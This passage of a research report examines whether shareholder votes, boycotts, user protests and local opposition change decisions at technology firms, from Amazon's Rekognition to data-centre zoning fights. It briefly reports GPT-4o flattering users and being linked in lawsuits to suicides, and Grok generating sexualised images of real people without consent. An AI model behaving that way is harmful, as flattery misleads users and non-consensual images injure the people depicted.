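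| Amazon, 2019 | Commission an independent study of Rekognition's risks | About 28% |
| Microsoft, 2021 | Report on how the company handles sexual harassment | 78% |
| Amazon, 2022 | Commission a study of Rekognition's risks | About 40% |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Meta, 2024 | Set targets for child safety and report on them | About 18% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.5% |
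| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether its human rights checks work | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of how it uses data for AI | 13.4% |

In 2019, Amazon shareholders voted on two proposals about the same product on the same day. The proposal for a study received more than ten times as many votes as the proposal to halt sales. Many investors will ask a company for information about a risk but leave the business decision to its managers. Sponsors know this, so most proposals ask for a report. Winning such a vote would usually bring a promise or, at most, a published document, and someone would still have to use the findings to change a contract.

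Amazon had tried to keep both shareholder proposals about Rekognition, its facial recognition software, off the ballot, but the SEC's staff refused to support the exclusion. The company continued to sell Rekognition to police until it paused those sales in June 2020. The votes may have made directors more familiar with the subject, but they did not lead to a change in the year after the meeting.

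Two months after Microsoft's 2021 shareholder vote on sexual harassment, its board hired a law firm to review the company's policies, and Microsoft published the results in November 2022. With 78% of votes against the board's recommendation, directors would have found it hard to do nothing. The request also cost Microsoft little compared with giving up a customer, so the rule set out earlier would give it a low V.

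The sponsors of the 2024 child safety proposal at Meta estimated that it won almost 60% of the votes cast by outside shareholders. That would have been a majority at a company with one vote per share, but Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes, so he could defeat the proposal even though the result was embarrassing.

Alphabet's investors cannot pass a proposal that Larry Page and Sergey Brin oppose, even if every other investor supports it. In June 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a coalition managing $1.15 trillion wanted the company to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, supported the effort.

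### Microsoft's human rights votes

Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its shareholder votes show more directly what investors think. In December 2024 its shareholders rejected six proposals, three of them on AI risks and one on military uses of its technology, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks to its business*. The following summer, 60 investors filed a proposal on human rights checks, citing reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI in attacks on Palestinian civilians. Microsoft disabled some services to the Israeli military's Unit 8200 before the proposal came to a vote.

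On 5 November 2025, a month before the meeting, Microsoft told investors in its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) about a new portal for reporting concerns and stronger human rights checks. Staff protests and The Guardian's August article had already given it reason to make these changes. The approaching vote may have influenced when it announced them, since the announcement let the board argue that it was already doing much of what the proposal asked for.

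Of the two largest proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services recommended voting for the proposal and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. GeekWire called the endorsement rare for a first-time filing. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal, saying it was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel.

Microsoft (2025) recorded about 1.34 billion votes for the proposal and 3.74 billion against. A separate proposal about data centres in Saudi Arabia and similar countries received slightly more support. Two proposals about censorship each received less than 1% of the vote, so investors did not support just any proposal that criticised the company.

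Microsoft published the summary of its investigation in June 2026, six months after the vote. Before the vote, it had already promised to share the findings, so the vote was probably not the main reason for publication. The sponsors were not satisfied. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained that in the summary Microsoft did not explain the investigators' methods, say whether the military had used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza, or set deadlines for improvements.

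The sponsors have refiled the proposal, and shareholders will vote on it on 8 December 2026. The text published by IPJC (2026), a religious centre for justice and peace, asks Microsoft's board to assess how well the company prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its products. Supporters have widened their case beyond Israel to include Immigration and Customs Enforcement and a Chinese surveillance company linked to the repression of Uyghurs.

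This year's 56 sponsors hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, almost four times what last year's sponsors held but still only about 0.01% of the company. With so few votes of their own, they depend on large funds to support the proposal. Even if it fails again, higher support would give directors a reason to worry about later elections. At the 2025 meeting, though, every director was re-elected with more than 91% of the vote, so most investors who wanted better human rights checks were not ready to remove the directors responsible for them.

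### Amazon's employees and the Climate Pledge

The employee climate campaign at Amazon combined a shareholder proposal with the threat of a walkout. In late 2018, a group of 28 current and former employees used shares from their pay to file the climate proposal described earlier. The group became known as Amazon Employees for Climate Justice.

In April 2019 the group published an open letter to Jeff Bezos and the board, and more than 8,700 employees eventually signed it. The letter went further than the proposal, asking Amazon to set firm targets for cutting emissions and to stop designing cloud services that help oil and gas companies find and extract more fuel.

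At the annual meeting on 22 May, Emily Cunningham, a designer at Amazon, presented the proposal and asked Bezos to come on stage to hear it, but he did not appear. About 30% of the votes were in favour, and the board was not obliged to respond.

On 9 September the group announced a walkout for 20 September, the day of a worldwide climate strike. The employees wanted Amazon to reach zero emissions by 2030, end its custom contracts with oil and gas companies and stop funding politicians who denied climate change. The day before the walkout, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge. Amazon promised to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040 and to run on renewable electricity by 2030, and ordered 100,000 electric delivery vans from Rivian. Employees still walked out. Bezos said Amazon would continue to work with energy companies.

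The walkout probably does not explain the whole pledge, despite the timing, because Amazon could hardly have arranged an order for 100,000 vans in ten days. It had invested in Rivian in February 2019 and said that month that it would publish its carbon footprint later in the year. World leaders were also about to meet at a United Nations climate summit, which gave any company a good occasion for an announcement.

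But the employees had filed their proposal before those February announcements. Their campaign may have influenced the plans from the start, and the walkout very probably affected the date and perhaps the ambition of the pledge. Separating these effects would require Amazon's internal papers. Although the shareholder proposal lost, it was useful because it got the employees a hearing at a public meeting and obliged the board to answer them in writing, four months before they asked colleagues to walk out.

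Amazon's emissions have risen by about a third since the pledge, from about 51 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2019 to about 68 million in 2024. Sales more than doubled in the same period, so emissions per dollar of sales fell. The pledge's target is also for 2040, which allows emissions to rise before then. The pledge may have kept emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, but by 2024 it had not produced the fall in total emissions that employees had asked for.

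In 2023 Amazon dropped an earlier promise, made in February 2019, to make half of its deliveries net zero by 2030. It explained that the Climate Pledge now covered the same goal with a later deadline.

### How often do private talks succeed?

Investors also try to change companies through letters and meetings, known as engagement. Researchers seldom see these exchanges, but *Active Ownership* (Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, 2015) draws on the records of a large asset manager. It examines 2,152 sequences of contacts with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009 about environmental, social and governance matters.

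About 18% of these engagement sequences succeeded, on average around a year and a half after the first contact. Success was more likely when a company had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change. On environmental and social questions, it also helped when several investors worked together. In the year after a successful engagement, companies' shares did about 7% better than expected. There was no such gain after unsuccessful engagements.

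The 18% success rate does not show how often the asset manager caused a company to change, because some companies would have made the change anyway and the asset manager chose which ones to approach. It also supplied the records and had an interest in counting successes. The share price results are even harder to interpret, because a company with improving prospects may find it easier to agree to an investor's request.

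Later studies report different success rates. Barko, Cremers and Renneboog (2022) studied one investor's engagements with 660 companies around the world between 2005 and 2014 and counted more than half as successful. Much of the difference is probably due to what each investor asked for and accepted as success, since a company can publish a policy more easily than it can leave a market. In *Coordinated Engagements*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li found that groups of investors did better when one took the lead and others supported it.

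A stronger design compares proposals that narrowly pass with those that narrowly fail. Whether a proposal gets 51% or 49% is partly chance, so the companies on either side should be similar in other ways. Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe used this method for governance proposals. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, cites their finding that passing one was associated with a 1.3% abnormal return, a rise in the share price beyond what overall market movements would predict.

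This is good evidence that some advisory votes matter to investors. It provides little evidence about surveillance or military AI, because proposals on those subjects rarely get close to 50% of the vote, and a higher share price does not mean that the people affected by a product are safer.

### The SEC withdraws from the process

Shareholder proposals were already becoming less common when the SEC began to reconsider them. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted 802 in the 2025 season, 14% fewer than the 929 a year earlier. Average support for environmental and social proposals had also fallen sharply since 2021, partly because large asset managers had become less willing to vote for them.

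The SEC then changed its own part in the process in several steps:

- In February 2025, staff issued new guidance on two grounds for exclusion, economic relevance and ordinary business, which made it easier for companies to leave proposals out.
- On 17 November 2025, staff stopped giving substantive answers to most requests for no-action letters, according to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process for 2026 Proxy Season* (2025).
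- On 14 August 2026, staff stopped answering the remaining requests, as Keel, May and Pustulka (2026), in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, describe.
- On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 altogether.

The SEC (2026) argues that the federal rule on shareholder proposals exceeds the agency's legal authority, intrudes on state law and has discouraged states from developing their own rules. If the rule is rescinded, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether shareholders can put a proposal on the ballot.

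Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has said that the first season without staff rulings "did not create the chaos that many feared". He pointed out that companies had excluded proposals at about the usual rate and that investors had filed only six lawsuits over exclusions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. This is some evidence that companies did not take advantage of the change. But a small investor may not be able to afford a lawsuit, so more than six sponsors may have had grounds to complain. Companies also knew that the rule was still in force and a court could apply it.

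James McRitchie, a shareholder rights advocate who wants Congress to oppose the repeal, objects that the SEC estimated the savings to companies, about $39.6 million a year or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but gave no dollar value to any benefit of the rule. He also criticises a related change that would let managers vote a shareholder's proxy on a proposal that reached the meeting but was not on the company's ballot, unless that shareholder ticked a box to prevent it. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) presents the box as a way for shareholders to keep control of their votes. However, most people leave default settings alone, so the change would probably favour managers.

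Public comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*), but this protects investors at only one company for one more year. At companies where directors can change the bylaws without a shareholder vote, directors could decide whether shareholders can vote on proposals that criticise them.

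### What stock market listings change at AI labs

Before an AI lab sells shares to the public, a few large investors can negotiate with it directly, as SoftBank did when it pressed OpenAI to restructure. Investors' leverage can therefore work against people who want a lab to be more cautious.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 spread its ownership more widely. A listed company must publish regular financial reports and describe its main risks, and investors can sue if they can show it misled them. Its share price also gives protesters a visible target. Employees who hold shares could file a shareholder proposal, as Amazon's staff did.

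Anthropic's shareholders may not get the chance to file proposals. Under the current SEC rule, someone who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day of trading could not file one until November 2027, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then.

Listing also does not necessarily give investors control of the board. Before its share sale, Anthropic gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to elect a majority of its directors. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares too, but its foundation still controls the board. These arrangements protect a lab's stated mission from investors who want faster profits, but they also shield its directors from investors who think the lab is taking too many risks, unless the trust or foundation agrees with those investors.

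## Do boycotts, user protests and local opposition change company decisions?

Advertisers and users can withdraw their business, but they have no vote at shareholder meetings. The largest advertiser boycott of Facebook, in July 2020, had little effect on its revenue and won only limited promises. User protests have made companies change particular products within weeks, though some of these changes lasted only a few months. Residents opposing data centres have had more success because local governments can refuse permission to build.

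### The advertisers' boycott of Facebook

On 17 June 2020 a coalition of American civil rights and campaign groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook throughout July. The campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit, made ten demands of Facebook, including a senior executive responsible for civil rights, regular outside audits of hate speech, and refunds for advertisers whose ads had appeared beside posts that Facebook later removed.

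More than 1,000 businesses joined the advertising boycott of Facebook, including Unilever, Verizon and Adidas. Facebook's share price fell by about 8% on 26 June, the day Unilever announced it would take part, but recovered within two weeks. Facebook's revenue for July to September was $21.5 billion, 22% more than a year earlier.

Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, most of them small businesses, and sold ad space through automated auctions. When a big brand leaves an auction, the next bidder gets the space for a little less, so Facebook loses only the difference in price. The 100 largest advertisers supplied 16% of its revenue in the second quarter. Even if all of them had left for a month and nobody had bought the space, Facebook would have lost only about 5% of a quarter's revenue.

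Most of the largest advertisers did not leave. The New York Times, using estimates from the analytics firm Pathmatics, found that nine of the top 100 had formally announced a pause in advertising. Small businesses had little reason to join, since many depended on online customers during the pandemic. Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to see in the results.

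Facebook did make some concessions. On 26 June Mark Zuckerberg announced a ban on ads that portray people of a particular race, religion or immigration status as a threat, and said the company would label posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy. In July Facebook promised to appoint a vice president for civil rights, and it filled the post in January 2021. But the findings of a civil rights audit that began in 2018 were also about to be published, so the concessions can't be credited to the boycott alone. The organisers met Zuckerberg on 7 July and complained afterwards that he had not committed to their demands.

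Zuckerberg had told employees that Facebook would not change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue". This suggests he also worried about inviting further demands (F in the rule set out earlier). In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, loosened its hate speech rules without facing a comparable boycott.

A company that relies more on large advertisers has more to lose from a boycott, but it may still refuse to change its policies. Many big brands stopped advertising on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and relaxed its moderation. In July 2023, Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The company, now called X, did not restore its old rules. In August 2024 it sued an advertisers' group, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, for allegedly organising an illegal boycott, and the group shut down within days.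 Musk had taken the company private, so it had no public shareholders who could complain about the lost revenue.

### Four products that companies changed

| Product | What critics wanted | Time to a decision | Part played by regulators | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo scanning, 2021 | Drop the plan | 29 days to a delay, 16 months to cancellation | Small | Yes, as far as is known |
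| Microsoft's Recall, 2024 | Make it secure and optional, or withdraw it | 18 days to make it optional, 24 to postpone it | British regulator made enquiries; Congress was questioning Microsoft about security | Partly: Recall came back, but with the new safeguards |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2025 | Bring the model back | One day | None known | No: OpenAI retired it six months later |
| Grok's image editing, 2026 | Stop it undressing people in photographs | About two weeks to a first limit, three to a broader one | Large: investigations and national blocks | Partly: reporters could still get such images weeks later |

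In August 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on an iPhone before they were uploaded to its iCloud storage. The software would compare the photos with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and after about 30 matches Apple's staff would review the pictures and report the user. More than 90 civil liberties groups and many security researchers objected because they feared that governments would make Apple search for other material, such as political images. Apple postponed the plan in September and said in December 2022 that it had dropped it.

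The campaign succeeded, but it sought to prevent possible government misuse of the scanning at the expense of some protection for children. Child safety groups had supported Apple's plan. In 2023 Apple sent 267 reports of suspected child abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports, while Google sent more than 1.4 million. A victim whose images had circulated online sued Apple in December 2024 for abandoning the plan. Whether one thinks the reversal reduced harm overall depends on how likely one thinks governments were to misuse the system.

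Recall takes a picture of a Windows user's screen every few seconds so that the user can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to turn it on by default. Security researchers then showed that an intruder could easily copy the database, which stored text from the screen without adequate encryption. Microsoft first made Recall optional, then announced a delay on 13 June, the day its president, Brad Smith, testified to a congressional committee about earlier security failures. The researchers had identified a specific fault that executives could fix, and the hearing added pressure to act quickly. Although some critics wanted Recall scrapped, Microsoft released it in April 2025 with encryption, and users have to choose to switch it on.

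When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users wanted it back, complaining that they had lost a warmer, more familiar companion. The next day, Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, who could have cancelled just as quickly. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because people on the free plan could not choose it.

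Here, too, the protesters' demand carried risks for other people. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Later that year, several families sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o valued the same emotional warmth that these families blamed, so responding quickly to customers was not necessarily safer.

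The protest over Grok, the chatbot built into X, was a simpler demand for protection. In late December 2025 users began asking it to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X limited image generation on its site to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

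By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation and the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents. Women whose photographs had been altered helped bring the problem to officials' attention, but X had a long record of resisting critics who lacked legal power, so regulators probably deserve most of the credit for the speed of the change. The new limits did not fully solve the problem. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the limits were introduced and still obtained sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent.

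These companies could reverse their decisions quickly because each concerned a new feature or an old model, and changing it cost little revenue. The same was true of Ring's cancelled partnership with Flock. OpenAI kept the Pentagon deal that set off the ChatGPT cancellation campaign and changed only the deal's wording. The four reversals are well known partly because the companies gave way, so they do not show how often users succeed. Counts of boycotts across industries, which the next section examines, are a better guide to the success rate.

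### How residents can stop a data centre

A developer usually needs several permissions before it can build a data centre:

- **Zoning.** If the land is reserved for farming, the local board must rezone it or grant a special permit. A planning commission normally holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and elected officials then vote.
- **Water and sewerage.** A city may have to agree to supply the site, or to annex it, meaning to bring it within the city's boundaries.
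- **Environmental permits.** Backup generators and gas turbines on the site generally need permits for air pollution.
- **Electricity.** State regulators often have to approve a utility's contract with a very large customer, or a new power line. Opponents can ask to take part in the hearing and question witnesses.

A data centre that needs zoning approval cannot go ahead unless officials grant it, whereas Project Maven, which Google employees opposed, would have continued unless executives decided to stop it. Officials hold the veto, but residents elect many of them, so local opposition can lead to a formal rejection. Residents have much less influence where zoning rules already allow data centres, because there may be no vote to contest.

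*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes local opposition in seven places. In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google used a shell company to conceal its identity for nearly six months, until a resident's records request led a local broadcaster to identify it. Crowds then attended public meetings, and Google withdrew its application minutes before the deciding vote. A formal refusal would have made it wait a year to apply again, instead of the three months required after a withdrawal.

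Officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, refused to let the developer Balico withdraw its plan for a data centre with a large gas power plant, and then rejected the plan by six votes to one. Three days earlier, an environmental law group had published a Harvard study estimating that pollution from the plant would cause $625 million in health costs.

Local disputes over data centres can continue after approval. The town council in Warrenton, Virginia, approved an Amazon data centre by four votes to three in 2023. All four members who had voted for it lost their seats in November 2024, the new council reversed the decision, and a court ruled the original permit illegal. In Peculiar, Missouri, the board approved rezoning unanimously, then removed data centres from the town's permitted uses six months later.

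Residents in these disputes often objected to secrecy as much as to the building, so the developers caused some of the opposition. Gutierrez found that a lack of transparency was the main complaint in four of the seven places, usually because officials had signed non-disclosure agreements or the developer would not name its customer.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

The website Heatmap counted two American data centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The figures for 2026 come mainly from two organisations, which count different things.

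Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs, counts data center projects that opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* gives the total for the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the total for the second. Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, focuses on projects that have stopped. Its count for July to September is the latest, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, breaks it down by cause.

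| Source and period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| TechSpot, citing Data Center Watch, April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 45 | $68 billion |
| Gutierrez, January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | AI projects cancelled, withdrawn or stalled mainly or largely because of opposition | 46 | $137–172 billion |
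| McLaren, citing Relae, July to September 2026 | Stopped after community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that 16 projects were stopped in the third quarter, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Johnson also gives the total value since 2024 as $271 million. This must be an error, probably for $271 billion, because the value for a single quarter was $64 billion.

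Gutierrez, who wrote the earlier study for Carbon Direct, is the most open about method. The study includes only projects that were meant to serve AI or belonged to a large technology company, and that failed mainly or substantially because of opposition. If the developer had disclosed how much power a project needed, the figure had to be at least 100 megawatts. The study leaves out projects that failed for other reasons, such as having no grid connection. But where a developer gave a business reason and organised opposition was clearly present, Gutierrez had to judge which was decisive, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the opposition.

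Developers withdrew 20 of the projects in the study before a formal vote, while officials refused only seven. Another 14 had stalled, so some may still go ahead. (The study's categories add up to 47, one more than its total.) The many withdrawals suggest that the threat of refusal is often enough to stop a project, much as Baron argued about boycotts. By the third quarter of 2026, local governments were acting more directly. They stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects, seven by refusing permission and four by banning data centres through zoning. Developers withdrew the other five.

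The dollar totals are less reliable than the project counts. They add up announced investments, which are often rough estimates and sometimes cover a campus that would take years to build. A developer may also spend the money elsewhere. Both organisations have some interest in making opposition look serious, because Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports and Relae's study advises developers on how to reduce the risk.

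Delays can also have several causes. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, February 2026) reported a forecast that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of limited power and shortages of grid equipment. A project held up by a zoning dispute might have had to wait for electricity anyway.

Local opposition has not stopped the data centre building boom. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the cancellations but argues that construction starts are still rising sharply. TechSpot reports that the projects disrupted in the second quarter made up more than half of the large ones that Data Center Watch had newly begun to track. That share may overstate how often residents disrupt data centres, because Data Center Watch studies opposition and is more likely to notice contested projects.

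### Who wins, and where the projects go

The number of organised groups opposing data centres more than doubled in early 2026, then grew much more slowly. Fortune (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. By the end of June there were 843, in every state except Hawaii.

Few of the successful campaigns were in the poorest places. Gutierrez examined the population within three miles of each of the 46 sites. Only two of these areas ranked in the top fifth nationally for low-income residents, and only four did for people of colour. The study includes only projects that opponents stopped or stalled, so it cannot show whether poorer communities lose more often or receive fewer proposals. If they do lose more often, one reason may be that they find it harder to hire lawyers and bring residents to council meetings.

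If a successful protest leads a developer to move to a town that cannot organise, the burden shifts to that town. Professor Aldrich of Northeastern University expects this to be common. "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate," Aldrich says in the university's *Economist Snapshot*. The developer Tract, for example, withdrew a $14 billion plan near Buckeye, Arizona, in 2024 and later pursued a project elsewhere in the Phoenix area.

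Some governments now adopt temporary bans on data centre construction before receiving a proposal, and Data Center Watch (2026) lists several in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Harpersville, Alabama, paused construction for six months, and Independence County, Arkansas, paused it until 2031 because of its limited water supply. New York has a year-long moratorium on the largest data centres. Statewide moratoria make it harder for developers to move to the next town, though they can still build in another state. Seventeen ballot measures on data centres also advanced during the 2026 elections.

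### Building after a refusal

A local refusal can fail because another government has authority over the same land. In June 2025 Pima County, Arizona, agreed to sell a site near Tucson to Beale Infrastructure for Project Blue, a data centre that Amazon originally intended to use. The sale depended on the city annexing the site, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) reports that the council unanimously refused on 6 August and that opponents in the chamber cheered.

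Beale had already told council member Nikki Lee that it would build in the region whatever the council decided (Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue not dead yet, Tucson officials warn*). It then waived the annexation condition, arguing that the clause existed to protect the buyer. Opponents wanted the county to refuse to complete the sale. But Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reported that a county supervisor thought only criminal or fraudulent conduct would justify that, and that a refusal would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit.

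Construction was under way by July 2026, when a local recycling company stopped selling water to the building crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). This was a minor setback for the project. Beale now aims to finish in 2028, a year after the original expected opening (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). Gutierrez's study includes Project Blue among its 46 cases, so such totals may include data centres that still get built.

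The council's refusal changed the project. Beale had planned to cool the buildings with city water and promised to be "net water positive" by paying for enough conservation and new supply to more than replace what it used. After the vote, Beale Infrastructure (2025) cancelled its plan to expand the city's system for reusing wastewater, and it later switched to air cooling. That should greatly reduce the site's water use, but air cooling usually needs more electricity, and Tucson lost the investment in its water system.

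In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer overcame a refusal by suing. On 10 September 2025, the township's board voted four to one against rezoning farmland for a data centre that Related Digital wanted to build for Oracle and OpenAI. Two days later, the company and the landowners sued the township for "exclusionary zoning", because its rules allowed industrial buildings in principle but set aside no land for them. *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*, from Inside Climate News, reports that the township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win. The landowners also planned to claim damages, which was a serious threat to a community of about 2,200 people.

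The board settled the following month, again by four votes to one. Planet Detroit (2025) describes the result as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court makes binding. Later attempts to stop the project failed:

- In January 2026 the board reversed a rezoning it had just approved, because the settlement did not require one. That left residents with no rezoning to put to a referendum, as ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) explains.
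- A judge refused to let a neighbour join the case, by which time construction had been going on for weeks (WXYZ's *Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene*).
- In August the board approved a property tax reduction for the project. A resident asked the state to stop it, arguing that the township had skipped required steps, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

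Developers can also challenge moratoria in court. CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium* (2026) reports on a similar lawsuit in another Michigan town. Large developers can usually afford a long case more easily than a small town can, so the legal power to block a project is worth less to a community that cannot pay to defend it.

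### Promises about power and water

Opposition has also led companies to offer better terms. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it the full cost of supplying its data centres, and that it would return more water than it uses and not ask for local property tax reductions. In March seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to pay for the new power their data centres need. These promises addressed complaints that residents had made for years, and Microsoft acknowledged local concerns when it announced its own. But the promises are voluntary, and the companies also had to satisfy politicians who were worried about electricity bills before the November elections.

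Residents will find it hard to check who pays for power lines and power stations, because that depends on contracts between companies and utilities and on how regulators divide the cost among customers. Michigan's regulators approved the contracts for the Saline project in December 2025 without the full hearing the state's attorney general had requested, and the public versions left out many of the terms. Power and water are also among the issues before a hearing on 9 December over Elon Musk's proposed $50 billion campus near Willcox, Arizona, according to Migoya (2026), in *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*.

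Saline's residents did not want the data centre, but they obtained firmer promises than most communities. Under the consent judgment, Related Digital may build on only 250 of its 575 acres and must restore the land if the site closes. It will make one-time payments of $14 million for fire services, farmland and community projects, and contribute at least $1.6 million a year to the township and $8 million to local schools. The company also says it will use water only for toilets and fire tanks. A court can enforce the judgment's terms, whereas Microsoft can change its January commitments at any time. The township got the judgment because it first refused the project and was sued.

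## How often does activism succeed, and does harm fall when it does?

In two studies of boycotts that large American newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005, Brayden King found success rates of 37% and about 25%. Researchers have also counted protests by technology workers, but those counts mostly describe who protested and why. None of these figures shows whether harm fell, because another supplier may take over the work that a company gives up.

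### Boycotts that reached the newspapers

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) uses reports from five national newspapers to compare publicly traded companies that gave in to boycotts with those that held out. According to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of 144 companies conceded. Companies whose sales had already been falling were no more likely to concede, which fits King's view that executives fear for their reputation more than their revenue.

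King's 2011 study covers the same years but a different sample, 133 boycotts aimed at 177 companies. The Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, puts the study's success rate at about 25%. The two rates may differ partly because one is a share of companies and the other a share of boycotts. King sums up the earlier research by writing that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts gain "some sort of concession".

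Companies' concessions to boycotts vary widely. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minorities. Burger King conceded less when a Christian group boycotted it in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes the group found offensive. After two months it bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

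King treats the Burger King advertisements as image management, but a less strict researcher might have counted them as a success. McDonnell and King examined 221 boycotts from the same period and found that companies made more of these "prosocial claims" after a boycott began. Soule's *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021) separates concrete concessions from symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. Counting all three gives a much higher success rate than counting only concrete concessions.

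The boycotts in King's 2011 data also had little in common with campaigns against cloud contracts or military AI. Religious grievances were the most common cause, at 23%, followed by racial discrimination (13%), the environment (11%), labour (10%) and faulty or unpopular products (9%). A 25% success rate is probably too optimistic for protests that demand a company give up a government customer, because that costs far more than withdrawing an advertisement.

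Researchers disagree about how much boycotts cost their targets. Soule, who argues that social movements improve companies' behaviour, cites a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s and a $50 million loss for the clothing company Fruit of the Loom during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. King says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". Both can be right, because Soule's examples are unusually large campaigns.

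A boycott can also lead a company's supporters to buy more of its products. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* describes a failed boycott of the food company Goya, whose supporters responded with a "buycott." Only 7% of American households bought Goya regularly, so far more people could start buying its products than could stop.

### Protests and share prices

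The estimate that protests lower share prices by 0.4 to 1.0% comes from King and Sarah Soule's 2007 study of 342 protests against listed companies that *The New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. For each company, they used the preceding 239 days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They compared the expected return with the actual one from 20 days before the protest to five days after.

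On average, the shares did about 1% worse than expected over the 26 days. But companies also announce earnings, mergers and layoffs, which can move the price. When King and Soule removed protests that coincided with such news, the average shortfall dropped to 0.4%. Over just the day of the protest and the day before, the shortfall was about 0.3% whether or not those protests were included. The smaller estimates are therefore more believable.

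Investors reacted mainly to protests about the company's own workers and customers. Other things being equal, returns were about four percentage points lower for protests about labour and five and a half points lower for protests about consumers. Longer newspaper articles were also associated with larger falls. King and Soule found no clear effect of environmental or moral issues, the number of protesters, or an accompanying boycott.

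This is discouraging for people who protest on behalf of strangers, as the Maven petitioners did. Investors can easily see that unhappy customers threaten profits, but may see no such threat in harm to people who never deal with the company. A lower share price puts pressure on a company, but King and Soule did not measure whether the companies then changed anything. Their data also end before most of today's technology companies existed. Baron (2003) had judged the earlier research on boycotts and share prices "largely inconclusive".

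### Counts of protests by technology workers

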